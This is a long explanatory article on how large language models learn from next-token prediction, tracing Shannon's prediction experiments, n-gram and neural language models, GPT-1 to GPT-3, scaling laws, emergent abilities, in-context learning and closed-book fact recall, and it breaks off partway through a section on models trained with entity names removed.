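# From next-token prediction to reasoning and knowledge retrieval: what large data, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning added to language models

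## What next-token prediction is

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Large language models, the kind behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, and their developers train them in stages. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text, and after each stretch an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the text that actually came next more probable. The result is called a base model. All later training is called post-training, and the assistants that people talk to have all had some.

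### Tokens, weights and probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 200,000 entries (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). Developers build it with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new unit. Common English words mostly end up whole, while rare words and words in other languages break into more pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Barolo explains that language models until recently miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because the network receives the word as one or a few numbered units rather than ten letters.

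A model's adjustable numbers are called weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Most pretraining text comes from the web. Barolo reports that pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, make up 85.3% of Dolma, an openly published pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens. Common additions to web text include books, code, academic papers and encyclopedias.

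Given the tokens so far (the context), the network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then raises e to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. These numbers are the probability distribution over the next token. In a simplified example from Jurafsky and Martin, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". A real model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, however small.

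Predicting one token at a time may look like a narrow skill, but it amounts to a model of whole texts. Write a text x as the tokens x₁, x₂, … up to x_T. Its probability is

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

or, in words, the product over all positions of the probability of each token given the earlier ones. This factorisation is the chain rule of probability and involves no approximation. A program that could supply every factor correctly would therefore have the right probability for any document whatever, including a proof, a recipe or a conversation between a customer and a librarian.

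### The cross-entropy loss

Training needs a single number that measures how bad the predictions are. Language models use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in the text.

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a training text contains "The capital of France is Paris", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 when predicting the last word. The loss for that word is −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The loss would be 0.11 if the probability were 0.9, 4.61 if it were 0.01, and zero only if it were 1.

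The training algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. At the output, the correct token's score gets an upward correction equal to one minus its probability, and every other token's score gets a downward correction equal to that token's probability. In the example, "Paris" gets a correction of 0.4 if the model gave it a probability of 0.6, but only 0.1 if the model gave it 0.9. The algorithm then passes these corrections backwards through the network to all the weights that contributed to the scores. Repeating this process over trillions of tokens produces a base model.

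The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text, not on any facts about France, and the same words can continue in several ways ("Paris", but also "a", "not" or "home to"). Suppose "Paris" follows in six cases out of ten and one other word follows in the remaining four. A model that gives "Paris" 0.6 and the other word 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. A more confident model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98, because its loss is much higher in the four cases where the other word follows. Training therefore pulls the probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. If a novel moves the French capital to Lyon, a high probability for "Lyon" lowers the loss within that novel. Because people's writing is never wholly predictable, the lowest possible average loss is above zero.

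### Generating text, and what a base model does with a question

A language model generates text by sampling. The program draws one token at random according to the predicted probabilities, appends it to the context, and runs the network again on the longer text with the same weights. In the example above, it might draw "all", and the new distribution would then have "the" at 0.77 and "your" at 0.17. The program repeats these steps until it draws a special token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can lead to different texts.

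A base model continues the text it is given, even when that text is a request. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. The prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences" produced another instruction of the same kind, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. The prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" produced an English sentence in which the dog crossed the road.

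Neither output is a mistake by the standard of pretraining. Lists of exercises are common on the web, so another exercise is a likely continuation after the first. For the same reason, a user who types a question about the capital of France may get a question about the capital of Germany. The same weights can produce an answer instead if the prompt resembles a different kind of document. If the prompt reads "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", then "Charles" becomes a probable next token and "Darwin" a probable one after it, because the training text includes many pages of questions with their answers.

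### What people used prediction for before

For most of their history, nobody expected next-word predictors to answer questions. Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs engineer who founded information theory, wanted to know how much information a letter of English carries. His 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* describes a game in which a person guesses an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and learns the right letter after each miss. In one passage the player guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, and most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways. In a second version the player kept guessing until the letter was right, and needed only one guess for 79 of 102 symbols. Accuracy rose with context, from 36% of first guesses when the player knew the previous two letters to 80% when the player knew the previous hundred.

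Shannon used such counts to calculate bounds on the entropy of English, which is the lowest average loss that any predictor with the same context could reach. He measured it in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). Someone who knew only that there are 26 letters and a space would need about 4.75 bits per letter. Knowing the letter frequencies lowers this to 4.03 bits, and knowing the frequencies of letter pairs lowers it to 3.32. With a hundred letters of context, Shannon estimated that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The samples were small, and he noted that the sampling error was considerable. He explained the players' success by saying that a speaker of a language "possesses, implicitly, an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language". He had in mind using prediction for communication, because a sender would need to transmit only the corrections if both ends of a line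 had identical predictors. In this work he used prediction to measure the entropy of English, and he did not train a machine to predict.

Engineers at IBM did, two decades later, for speech recognition. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that the company took up the subject out of a worry that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and speech looked like something that would use up a lot of it. His group, which started in 1972, treated recognition as a search for the word string W that maximises

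P(A | W) × P(W)

where A is the recorded sound. The first factor says how likely the words are to produce that sound. The second says how likely anyone is to utter those words in the first place, and the group named the component that supplies it the language model. Its job was to help choose between transcriptions that sound alike, to prefer "two ships" to "too ships".

A linguist in the group offered to "just make a little grammar" but never did, and the engineers counted words instead. A trigram model estimates the probability of a word from the two words before it, by counting how often the three occur together in a large text. Models that use the previous n−1 words are called n-gram models. Ordinary speech is full of triples that don't appear in the training text. Raw counts give these a probability of zero, so a recogniser that relies on them gets any sentence containing one wrong.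 To fix this, Jelinek and his colleagues combined the trigram frequencies with those of word pairs and single words. They used this method in a system with a 5,000-word vocabulary that by 1984 ran in close to real time, provided the speaker paused after each word.

Even with blending, a table of counts treats every word as unrelated to every other. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) calculated in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* that a full table for ten consecutive words from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need 10⁵⁰ entries. Their network gave each word a vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers, and computed the next-word probabilities from the vectors of the last few words. Training adjusted the vectors together with the other weights, using the same kind of step as in the "Paris" example. Words with similar roles end up with similar vectors, so a training sentence about a cat walking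 in a bedroom also raises the probability of one about a dog running in a room.

Bengio and colleagues compared the models by perplexity, a term that also comes from the IBM group. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, or in effect the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. On the Brown corpus, about a million words of varied English, the best n-gram model had a perplexity of 312, and the neural network, averaged with a trigram model, had 252. On 14 million words of news, the figures were 117 and 109. The network also improved when given four words of context instead of two, while the n-gram models did not. Training required heavy computation, about three weeks on 40 processors for the news corpus. The intended applications were still speech recognition, translation and information retrieval.

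The transformer, designed in 2017 for machine translation, made longer contexts practical. Each token again starts as a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to each token's vector a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it. The network computes these weights anew for every text. The vector for "bank" starts out the same everywhere but ends up different after "river" than after "deposited money at the". Because each position draws only on earlier ones, the network can compute its predictions for all positions of a training text in parallel, and they all count towards the loss. Current models can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens of context, compared with at most five words for the 2003 network.

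Even then, left-to-right prediction was not obviously the right training objective. *The Objective Wars*, an essay on the history of training objectives, describes how BERT, a 2018 Google model that learned to fill in blanked-out words using the text on both sides, beat OpenAI's first GPT on the standard tests of the day, which mostly involved classifying text. Left-to-right prediction won out once researchers wanted models to write text. It has newer rivals, such as diffusion models, which start from text that is all blanks and fill in many at a time.

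### The later stages, and the question

Until about 2019, people usually handled a language task by collecting labelled examples of it and training a classifier on them. A language model was at most a component or a starting point. With OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, people began to write the task into the prompt and let the model continue the text.

Three kinds of post-training followed. Instruction tuning continues next-token training on instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model on people's comparisons of responses, then trains the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding problems, and makes responses that pass the check more probable.

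Current language models answer questions, follow instructions and work through long problems, although the objective for most of their training scores only next-token prediction and has no term for truth, tasks or reasoning. One explanation is that predicting text well enough already requires many of these abilities. For example, reliably predicting what follows "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic, and predicting what follows "'A Room of One's Own' was written by" takes some literary history. On this view, the later training stages mostly make existing abilities dependable, which researchers call elicitation. Another explanation is that post-training, especially reinforcement learning, creates abilities that the base model could not practically reach. Experiments can test these views by measuring what a base model can do with the right prompt or over enough attempts.

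## How prediction on large data taught models tasks

Between 2017 and 2020, OpenAI built four models that showed what other tasks a model can learn from next-token prediction. The first could tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones after researchers fitted a small classifier to it. The last, GPT-3, could attempt dozens of tasks when given a few examples of each in its prompt.

### The sentiment neuron and GPT-1

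Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network, an older design than the transformer, read one character at a time and kept a running summary of the text in 4,096 numbers, called units. Training took about a month and used no labels.

The researchers then ran labelled film reviews through the trained network and fitted a simple linear classifier to the 4,096 numbers. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, the classifier was right 91.8% of the time, against 90.2% for the previous best system, a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's blog post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier matched the previous system with 232 labelled examples, while that system had used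 6,920.

A single unit held nearly all of this information. A threshold on its value separated positive from negative reviews on another film dataset with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at its positive extreme during generation, the network wrote positive reviews. At the negative extreme, it wrote mostly negative ones, though phrases such as "Great little item" still appeared occasionally. The unit probably formed because a reviewer's opinion influences the choice of words in the rest of the review, so tracking that opinion lowers the network's loss.

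The network did poorly at judging how close in meaning two image captions are, and on Yelp reviews of businesses it did slightly worse than a classifier that just counted short word sequences. The same reasoning explains these limits, since a network has little need to track hospitality or location when predicting reviews of products like hammocks and phone cords.

The 2018 model now known as GPT-1 was trained on broader text, over 7,000 unpublished books, and used a transformer instead of the recurrent network. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues first trained it to predict the next token, then fine-tuned a copy for each task by continuing to train it on labelled examples with a small new output layer. To avoid redesigning the network for every task, they turned each input into a single sequence of text. For multiple-choice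 questions, they joined the passage, the question, a separator and one candidate answer, and the model scored each candidate in turn.

GPT-1 had the best published results on 9 of 12 datasets. It averaged 74.7 on a group of eight tasks, compared with 59.9 for the same network without pretraining. To explain what pretraining added, Radford and colleagues hypothesized that the model learns to perform many of the tasks because doing so improves its predictions. They tested this on the pretrained model before any fine-tuning. For sentiment, they added the word "very" to the end of a review and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. For multiple-choice questions, they picked the answer to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. Scores on these tests rose steadily as pretraining went on.

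### GPT-2's argument that a task is text

If a model has the ability before fine-tuning, a suitable prompt might be enough to bring it out. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 GPT-2 paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues, argued this in three steps.

A system for one task estimates p(output | input). A system for many tasks needs

p(output | input, task)

because the same English sentence might call for a French translation, a summary or a correction. Earlier multitask systems often built the task into the network, for example with a separate component for each one. But people can also state a task in words. A translation example then becomes a single sequence, made up of "translate to french", the English text and the French text. Once task, input and output are all text, the probability above is one of the conditional probabilities that a language model already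 computes.

Ordinary web pages contain examples of tasks such as translation, though nobody wrote them to train a model. Radford and colleagues list several from GPT-2's training text. One page gives the French phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement", then the words "translated to English" and "Patented without government warranty". In another example, a man who dislikes the word "perfume" says it is somewhat better in French, "parfum", and a news story quotes a Canadian politician's French post with a translation. Text contains examples of other tasks too. OpenAI's *Image GPT*, a later post about applying the method to pictures, notes that questions in text are often followed by answers and passages by summaries, whereas an image's pixels include no clear label for what it shows.

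The third step is the paper's claim that the global minimum of the language modelling objective is also a global minimum of the supervised objective. Supervised training on a task uses the same loss as language modelling, but adds it up over only the output tokens instead of every token. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, so a model with the lowest possible loss on whole texts also has the right probabilities for the output tokens, and therefore the lowest possible loss on the task.

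No real model reaches that minimum, and GPT-2 was far from it, since its predictions on held-out text were still improving when training stopped. Before reaching the minimum, a model can lower its loss in many ways, and learning to translate may be among the last. Suppose one training token in 100,000 belongs to a French translation. Learning French well enough to lower the loss by 3 nats on each of those tokens would lower the average loss by only 0.00003 nats. A tiny improvement on common English words would lower it more. In preliminary experiments in a setting they call "slightly toy", Radford and colleagues found that large models could learn several tasks by predicting text, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

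Even a model with the lowest possible prediction loss would repeat people's mistakes as often as people make them in the training text. By this argument, predicting text can teach a model to perform tasks the way people perform them in that text. Experiments are needed to find out how much of this a model learns and in what order.

### What GPT-2 could do

To collect demonstrations from as many subjects as possible, Radford and colleagues gathered pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. This gave them slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text. They removed Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it. They named the largest of their four models, with 1.5 billion weights, GPT-2, and tested it without any fine-tuning. In the results below, F1, ROUGE and BLEU all measure the overlap between the model's words and a reference answer, on a scale up to 100.

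| Task | Prompt | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | Passage, conversation so far, "A:" | 55 F1 | 89 for people |
| News summaries | Article, then "TL;DR:" | 21.4 ROUGE | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article |
| English to French | Example pairs, then a sentence | 5 BLEU | Slightly more for word-by-word substitution |
| French to English | Example pairs, then a sentence | 11.5 BLEU | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
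| Fact questions (Natural Questions) | Example questions and answers, then a question | 4.1% correct | 30 to 50% for systems that search documents |

The CoQA score was the most impressive, because the model matched or beat three of four baseline systems without training on the more than 127,000 question-answer pairs they had used. Some of its correct answers came from shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the passage. The French results were poor but surprised the researchers, who had filtered non-English pages out of the training data. Only about 10 MB of French remained, roughly 500 times less than unsupervised translation systems normally used.

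Summarisation gives the clearest evidence that words in a prompt can select a task. GPT-2's summarisation score fell from 21.4 to 15.0 when the prompt left out "TL;DR:", the abbreviation for "too long; didn't read" that web users put before a summary. Even so, Radford and colleagues judged GPT-2's performance without fine-tuning to be far from usable in practice. On several tasks it only just beat trivial methods, and the smaller models did not beat them. On fact questions, the smallest model was no more accurate than a program that always gave the most common answer to each type of question, which was right about 1% of the time.

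### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

A larger model was the obvious next test. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens each. The largest is GPT-3. They tested all eight in three settings. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt contains as many as fit, usually 10 to 100. The weights stay the same in all three, so anything the model gains from the examples is in-context learning. (By these definitions some of GPT-2's "zero-shot" tests were few-shot.)

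Over 42 benchmarks taken together, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with size and few-shot accuracy rose faster. SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, gives a similar picture. These are average scores on its development set:

| Weights | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| 350 million | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.2 |
| 760 million | 46.8 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
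| 1.3 billion | 49.6 | 57.8 | 60.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 50.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 52.3 | 59.7 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion | 54.4 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| 175 billion | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 |

The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores grows from about 10 points for the smallest model to 15 for the largest. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models are better at learning from context. Part of the gap is an artefact of one of the eight tasks, WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Every model scored zero on WiC in the zero-shot setting, although guessing gives 50%. If those scores were 50, the gap would still widen, but from about 3 points to 9.

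Examples can help just by showing what kind of answer a test requires. In LAMBADA, a language model must supply the last word of a passage. Without examples, nothing in the prompt shows that the sentence must end with the next word, so the model often continues with something sensible but wrong. A set of fill-in-the-blank examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%. A single example lowered it to 72.5%, and the full set lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points.

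Other tests suggest that examples in the prompt do more than clarify the question. Brown and colleagues inserted random punctuation and spaces between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original. GPT-3 recovered 8% of the words zero-shot, 45% one-shot and 67% few-shot. Such puzzles are probably rare on the web, so the model seems to have learned the task from the prompt, although similar ones may have appeared in its training data. With examples, it also added two-digit numbers without error and three-digit numbers with 80% accuracy. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test, and many wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, an error that a memorised table of sums would not explain.

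The same paper also reports failures. No model could reverse the letters of a word. GPT-3 stayed at chance on WiC even with 32 examples, and trying several phrasings of the question didn't help. On the SuperGLUE test set, GPT-3 scored 71.8, just above a fine-tuned BERT at 69.0 but well below the best fine-tuned system at 89.0.

### What scaling laws predict

The decision to build a model as large as GPT-3 rested on evidence that loss falls predictably with scale. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many models and found that the loss falls as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of text and the amount of computation, as long as the other two are not limiting factors. This means that each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by the same factor, which was about 0.84 for the number of weights. Brown and colleagues report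 that the trend for computation continued over a further hundredfold increase with at most a slight departure.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put weights and text into one formula, fitted to more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and L the loss in nats per token. The first term estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and corresponds to Shannon's entropy of English. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of weights, and the third is the loss added by training on finite data. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, the second and third terms are about 0.06 and 0.25, so limited data added about four times as much loss as limited size.

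Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra computation to make models larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that weights and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, and tested this with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Training it took about as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on most tests. The formula's exact constants are less certain than this result. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots, found that the formula fitted the data poorly, and estimated the first term at 1.82 instead of 1.69.

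Such formulas let a developer forecast a large model's loss from the losses of small ones. Developers can't use them to forecast a particular ability, such as addition, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens have little to do with that ability. GPT-3's loss followed the curve, but its accuracy at arithmetic followed no comparable curve. The model with 13 billion weights solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and under 10% of every other kind of arithmetic problem, while the full model solved nearly all of the two-digit problems and most of the three-digit ones.

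### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. It calls them emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extending the smaller models' results. One example is WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, but PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, did better. The paper also lists ways of prompting that help only large models, such as asking for intermediate steps.

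Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five tokens and earns credit only if all five are right. If the probability of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as models grow, the probability of a fully correct answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Each token's probability improves steadily, but the score appears to jump. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens would need changing to correct each answer, the curves became smooth. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, involved two all-or-nothing metrics. They also produced "emergent" abilities on purpose in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

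A base model that scores near zero may already have most of an ability, which matters when judging what later training adds. But the jump in exact answers is real in practice, whatever causes it, because someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with only four of five digits right. Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same pretraining loss. On several tests, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous metrics.

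Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same small models repeatedly from different random starting weights. On some tasks, models of the same size either learned the skill or failed to, depending on their starting weights, and the share of runs that succeeded changed smoothly with size. A researcher who trains one model per size would see a sudden jump. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed published data and found that task performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. So Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about many of the famous examples, but Wei and colleagues' practical worry, that the loss can't be used to predict which task a larger model will manage next, still stands.

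### Two accounts of in-context learning

GPT-3 gets better at a task when its prompt includes a few examples, even though its weights stay fixed. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a possible explanation. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention operations, called heads, that run in parallel. Some pairs of heads work together to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if "Captain Varga" has appeared once in a story and the latest word is again "Captain", these heads make the model more likely to predict "Varga" next (treating each word as one token).

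1. A head in an early layer adds to each token's vector some information about the token just before it. The vector for "Varga" now carries a trace of "Captain".
2. At the second "Captain", a head in a later layer gives high weight to earlier positions whose trace matches the current token. Most of the weight goes to "Varga".
3. That head copies what it finds there to the output, which raises the probability of "Varga" as the next token.

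The second head, called the induction head, works on names and random strings that never appeared in training, because its rule depends only on the order of tokens in the context. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training. In the same short period, the models become much better at using context, as measured by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Single-layer models, which cannot contain the two-step circuit, do not show this change. Removing the induction heads from small models also removed most of the benefit from context, but for large models the evidence was only correlational. Copying "Varga" is also much simpler than translating a sentence, though the researchers suggested that some heads match similar meanings as well as identical tokens.

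The other account starts from the statistics of the training text. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, note that a document usually keeps to one subject and format, which they call its concept. To predict the later tokens well, a model has to work out the concept from the earlier ones. A few-shot prompt resembles a document whose concept is the task, and an ideal predictor would weigh up the possibilities:

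p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

with the sum running over all concepts. Suppose that 1% of documents that begin like the prompt are English–French word lists, and that each further word pair is ten times as probable in such a list as elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the text is a word list rises to 9% after one pair, 50% after two and 91% after three. The model's predictions move towards French words accordingly, with no change to its weights. Xie and colleagues generated artificial documents with hidden concepts, trained small networks on them, and found that the networks could then learn from examples in a prompt. Recurrent networks could do so as well as transformers, so on this account the structure of the data matters more than any particular circuit.

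If prompts work by identifying a task the model already knows, the subject and format of the examples should matter more than their answers. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, where replacing the correct labels in classification examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy in most cases. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei, Wei and colleagues swapped the labels so that positive reviews were marked negative and negative ones positive. Small models mostly ignored the swap, but the largest followed it despite what they had learned in pretraining. Recognising a familiar task therefore explains part of in-context learning, but large models can also learn a new rule from the prompt, as GPT-3's punctuation puzzles suggested.

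The two accounts are compatible because one describes circuits and the other describes the calculation that circuits might approximate. Recent studies of training have complicated both. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different kinds of attention heads in 12 language models. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on "function vector" heads, whose output encodes the task, and much less on induction heads, especially in the larger models. Many function vector heads had started as induction heads and changed their function later in training. Induction may therefore be more a stage in the development of few-shot learning than the mechanism behind it.

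In-context learning can also fade as training continues. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of images and labels. The networks first learned to read the right label off the context, then gradually came to rely on pairings stored in their weights. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that small networks trained on few distinct tasks soon memorised them. The more tasks there were, the longer the networks kept a general method that also worked on new ones. Both results come from small networks trained on artificial data, but they fit the reasoning behind GPT-2's training set, which Radford and colleagues had made as varied as they could.

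## How facts enter the weights and how a question gets them out

In-context learning draws on information in the prompt, but language models can also state facts that appear nowhere in it, such as the year of a battle or the author of a novel. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, because the facts must come from the model's weights, also called parameters. The model learns these facts as it learns grammar, through next-token prediction.

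### Why prediction rewards memorising

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the band Oasis's first gig, at the Boardwalk club. Suppose a training text contains "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk". Someone who knows English can tell that a venue should follow "the", but not which one. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a thousand plausible venues gives "Boardwalk" a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9 nats. A model that has stored the link between the band and the club might give it 0.9, for a loss of 0.1. Grammar and general knowledge of music cannot close that gap, so the model has to store the fact unless the club's name appears earlier in the text.

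Each time the training text repeats the fact, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make "Boardwalk" more probable after words like these. A fact on ten thousand pages gets ten thousand such adjustments, but a fact on one page gets only one, which adjustments for later text may undo. If the model has stored nothing about a band, its probabilities still favour some plausible venue. This is one source of hallucinations (plausible false statements presented as fact).

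### Testing models without letting them look anything up

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a test of how many facts a pretrained model has stored. The test turned database entries into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked whether a model with no training on the test ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. The main set had 34,039 facts of 41 kinds from Wikidata, a large public database.

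BERT, Google's fill-in-the-blank model, got 32.3% of these facts right, while always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact would have scored 22.0%. BERT did best on one-to-one facts such as capital cities, at 74.5%. On a smaller set of facts, it got only 1.4% of birth dates right. Two models that predicted the next word scored 18.3% and 8.9% on the larger set, but they had trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, while BERT had trained on 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books.

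Some of BERT's correct answers were probably guesses. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT gave Rome and Florence almost the same probability, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. The right answer is Florence, but a model could produce that list from the Italian-sounding name alone. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of such tests, cites several studies in which BERT relied on surface cues, and others in which its accuracy fell sharply after researchers added negations or irrelevant statements. For instance, BERT hardly distinguished "Birds can ___" from "Birds cannot ___". Petroni and colleagues had argued that their scores were a lower bound, because they asked for each kind of fact in only one way and another wording sometimes worked better. A test with one fixed wording can miss facts the model has stored and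 also count lucky guesses as knowledge.

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tried something closer to ordinary use. In closed-book question answering, the model gets a question and nothing else, like a student in an exam without notes. They used T5, a Google model trained mainly to restore missing stretches of text, and fine-tuned it on questions with their answers. Brown and colleagues later gave the same tests to GPT-3 without any fine-tuning. These are the scores on TriviaQA, a collection of questions from quiz websites:

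| Model | Weights | Fine-tuned on quiz questions | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 220 million | Yes | 29.1 |
| T5 | 770 million | Yes | 35.9 |
| T5 | 3 billion | Yes | 43.4 |
| T5 | 11 billion | Yes | 50.1 |
| T5 with extra training on names and dates | 11 billion | Yes | 60.5 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 175 billion | No | 64.3 |
| GPT-3, one example | 175 billion | No | 68.0 |
| GPT-3, several examples | 175 billion | No | 71.2 |

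Larger models recalled more. The extra training in the fifth row used Wikipedia sentences with a name or date blanked out, so the model was trained only to predict the tokens that carry facts. This raised the score by 10 points with no change in model size.

Fine-tuning on quiz questions makes T5's results harder to interpret, because the model could learn answers from those questions. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, report that about a third of TriviaQA's test questions have a close match among its training questions. When they fine-tuned a similar model, BART, on WebQuestions, another standard question set, 604 of BART's 609 correct answers also appeared as answers in the training data. On a new test with almost no repeated questions, BART scored 1.5%.

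GPT-3 had no practice questions beyond the few in its prompt, so its scores are better evidence that pretraining alone stores facts, although its web text may have included some quiz pages. On WebQuestions, it scored 14.4% with no examples in the prompt and 41.5% with several. On Natural Questions, where GPT-2 had scored 4.1%, the examples raised GPT-3's score from 14.6% to 29.9%. A few dozen examples can't contain the answers to thousands of other questions, so most of the additional correct answers must have come from the weights.

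### Taking the names out of the training text

If models store facts because the facts help them predict text, then a model trained on text where facts don't help should recall few of them. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained pairs of models that differed only in their training text. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary text, and the other on the same text after a program had replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184. An entity kept the same placeholder throughout a document, but the placeholder carried no meaning from one document to the next. The second model could still learn that people are born in places, but remembering where a particular person was born could not lower its loss.

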